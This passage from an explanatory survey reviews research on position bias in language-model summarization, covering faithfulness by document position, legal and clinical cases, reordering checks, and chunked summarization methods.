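The same study then kept the first and last documents and replaced everything between them with random texts. On sets of five news articles, the decoder-only models still reached 78% to 90% of their original average score across five measures. This average understates the loss because one of the five, BERTScore, hardly changes even for poor summaries. On a measure that counts facts shared with the human summary, Llama-2-7B's score fell by about a third, from 19.06 to 12.39.

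A newer decoder-only model showed a smaller effect. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. By BERTScore, the overviews were closer to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04, and the second and third positions did not differ. Position accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores and had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or factual consistency. The result suggests that wording or emphasis shifted slightly towards the first article, but it doesn't show that the model left out facts from the others.

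### Unsupported sentences by position

A summary can also cover a document but get it wrong. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, studied faithfulness, which is whether the source supports what the summary states. For a summary with sentences $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$, their score is

$$F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M(d_i,s_j)$$

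where $M$ is the verdict of MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, on whether document $d_i$ supports sentence $s_j$. Taking the maximum credits each sentence to its best-matching document. Without it, a summary with one correct sentence about each of five documents would score only 20%, because each document supports only one sentence.

All the models in this test were decoder-only. On four of six datasets, sentences about the middle documents were less faithful than those about the first and last. Wan and colleagues then ranked the documents by their similarity to the human summary and had GPT-4o summarize them with the most important ones first, in the middle or last:

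| Documents | Original order | Important ones first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers, by section | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers, by section | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Sets of scientific abstracts | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay, 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for important news articles and abstracts, but position hardly affected the scores for sections of a single paper. On SummHay, the summaries were most faithful when the important documents came last, scoring 21.9 points higher than when they came first. These inputs average about 88,000 words, which probably fills most of GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens. This fits the finding of *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that the beginning loses its advantage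 in very long inputs while the end keeps it, although that study used short true-or-false problems hidden in unrelated text, not summaries. Still, putting the most important report first may be the wrong choice for a very long input.

Faithfulness scores don't count omissions. A summary that ignores the middle documents altogether can score 100, because every sentence it does contain has support.

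### Court cases and patient records

Journalists put the main facts first, but judges and doctors often don't. *ARC* (2025) examined how GPT-4o and other language models summarize the arguments in long Canadian court cases. The models' summaries drew mostly on the beginning and end of each case, while the human summaries did not. For scientific articles, the human summaries were closer to the models' in which parts of the text they drew on, so the same bias probably did less harm.

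Legal summaries also differ in which parts of a document they draw on. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* traced the sentences of human-written summaries in several collections back to their sources. The sources were evenly spread through the documents in every collection except LexAbSumm, a legal one, where more came from the end. A model that uses only the opening would do badly on these documents, and a model that skips the middle would do badly on the Canadian cases.

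The evidence for patient records is more limited. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that picks out the sentences relevant to a request before the model responds. Accuracy was 25.3% overall and highest, at 38.5%, when the evidence was near the start of the record. The paper concludes that human oversight remains essential. The test provides little evidence about summaries in particular because it used only 83 instructions, 30 of them with the evidence in the middle of the record, and mixed summaries with questions about single facts.

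### Checks that change the input

The experiments above suggest that anyone with a set of documents can check for position bias by summarizing them in several orders and comparing the conclusions. The check doesn't require every order. Olabisi and Agrawal's three grouped orders are rotations, in which the first group moves to the back and the others move up. Six documents have 720 possible orders, but six rotations put every document in every position once, so the check takes six summaries instead of one.

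Models that choose words partly at random can produce different summaries from the same input, so the user should first summarize the input twice in the same order. Differences between orders are evidence of position bias only if they are larger than the differences between those two summaries. The user should also compare the summaries' claims, such as whether a treatment works, because overall quality scores missed the effect in both the medical reviews and the tweets. If summaries from different orders disagree, the check shows that order matters for this input but not which summary is right.

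A second check is to move the document containing one important fact to the beginning, middle and end of the input and see whether the fact appears in the summary each time. This works for separate documents but less well for a single report, where moving a section also makes the text less coherent. The results also apply only to inputs of similar length, because a fact that is included when it sits in the middle of ten pages may be left out when it sits in the middle of 200.

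A third approach leaves the input unchanged and checks which source sentences are missing from the summary. *ThreadSumm* (2026), a method for summarizing online discussions, includes an example in which the summary represented 56 of 62 source sentences. The six missing sentences were spread throughout the thread, so the summary did not obviously neglect any one part of it. But this count gives a greeting the same weight as a key argument.

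*OmitEHR* (2026) adds a measure of importance for hospital records. One model estimates the probability that a clinician would include each source sentence in the summary, and a second step grades whether the summary states it directly, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out. An important sentence that is missing from the summary is a candidate omission. The first model learns importance from clinicians' past summaries, so it may also learn to rate whatever they routinely left out as unimportant.

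Automated checkers can also have position bias. Wan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments of faithfulness with human ones and found that, on one news collection, its accuracy ranged from 52.2% to 60.0% depending on the order of the documents, where guessing would score 50%. They recommend checking the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. This removes the effect of order and lowered average accuracy across eight datasets only from 64.1% to 63.3%, though neither method is accurate enough to replace a human reader.

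*One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in notes written by AI medical scribes, reports a similar bias in its own checking panel. On a scale from 0 (the start of the note) to 1 (the end), the errors the panel confirmed had an average position of 0.465, compared with 0.525 for all suspected errors. The study attributes this difference to bias in the checking, though real errors could also be more common early in a note.

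### Summarizing in parts

If models neglect the middle of a long input, one remedy is to split the input into shorter parts. In hierarchical summarization, the model summarizes each part separately and then summarizes the summaries. In incremental summarization, it reads the parts in order and updates one running summary.

*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* tested two methods that summarize a document in parts of about 2,000 tokens. It used 225 long documents in which the material for the human summary began at least 1,200 words in. Both methods significantly improved the summaries written by Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model. They helped on scientific papers, perhaps because papers divide naturally into sections, but seem to have made summaries of other kinds of text worse. For GPT-3.5, they did worse than adding a sentence to the prompt asking the model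 to pay attention to the middle.

Splitting the input into parts also saves computation, as SLED's chunking does. Dividing 16,000 tokens into eight parts cuts the comparisons between tokens to an eighth, not counting the final merge, though this saving matters less if the summary gets worse.

Wan and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, merging partial summaries and incrementally updating a summary both produced less faithful results than a single ordinary prompt on every dataset they tried. Incremental updating tended to keep either the summary of the first document or the content of the last one, which replaced one position bias with another. Summarizing the documents in every possible order and merging the results, which takes 120 summaries for five documents, was also worse than the ordinary prompt. Merging uses summaries rather than the source, so it can't recover details lost in the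 first step. Encoding passages separately, as fusion-in-decoder does, avoids this because the decoder still attends to the full text of every passage.

Asking GPT-4o to focus on the first or last documents often made its summaries more faithful to them, but asking it to focus on the middle worked on only two datasets. On PubMed papers, the instruction to focus on the beginning improved faithfulness to the middle the most.

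DeYoung and colleagues had the model write five varied summaries, then used a separate program to pick the one whose conclusion best matched the documents. This method didn't try to change how the model reads. For films, the target was the share of positive reviews, and for medical reviews, it was the majority verdict of the individual trials. The program judged each document separately, so the target didn't depend on their order. If none of the five medical summaries matched, the system gave no summary.

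In the table, $R^2$ measures how closely the verdicts' sentiment follows the share of positive reviews, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 measures how often the medical summaries agree with the pooled statistical result, giving equal weight to "effect" and "no effect". The human summaries scored 0.697 on $R^2$ and 0.577 on F1.

| Model | Films, $R^2$: one summary | Best of five | Medical, F1: one summary | Best of five | Medical reviews left without a summary |
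|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 0.530 | 0.694 | 0.568 | 0.633 | 35.5% |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.749 | 0.526 | 0.617 | 28.3% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.487 | 0.618 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 (decoder-only) | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 45.0% |

The encoder-decoders gained the most. For the film *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, where 37% of the reviews were positive, the five verdicts had estimated sentiments between 0.24 and 0.43, and the method picked the one at 0.41. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced each verdict, also preferred PRIMERA's selected verdicts. But they compared verdicts only for the fifth of films where the two methods differed most, so the typical benefit is smaller.

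The medical gains have a larger drawback, because the new scores cover only the reviews the system summarized, which were probably the easier ones. The method also controls only the chosen property, which a program must be able to measure. A summary that reaches the right conclusion about a drug can still leave out the trial that reported its side effects.
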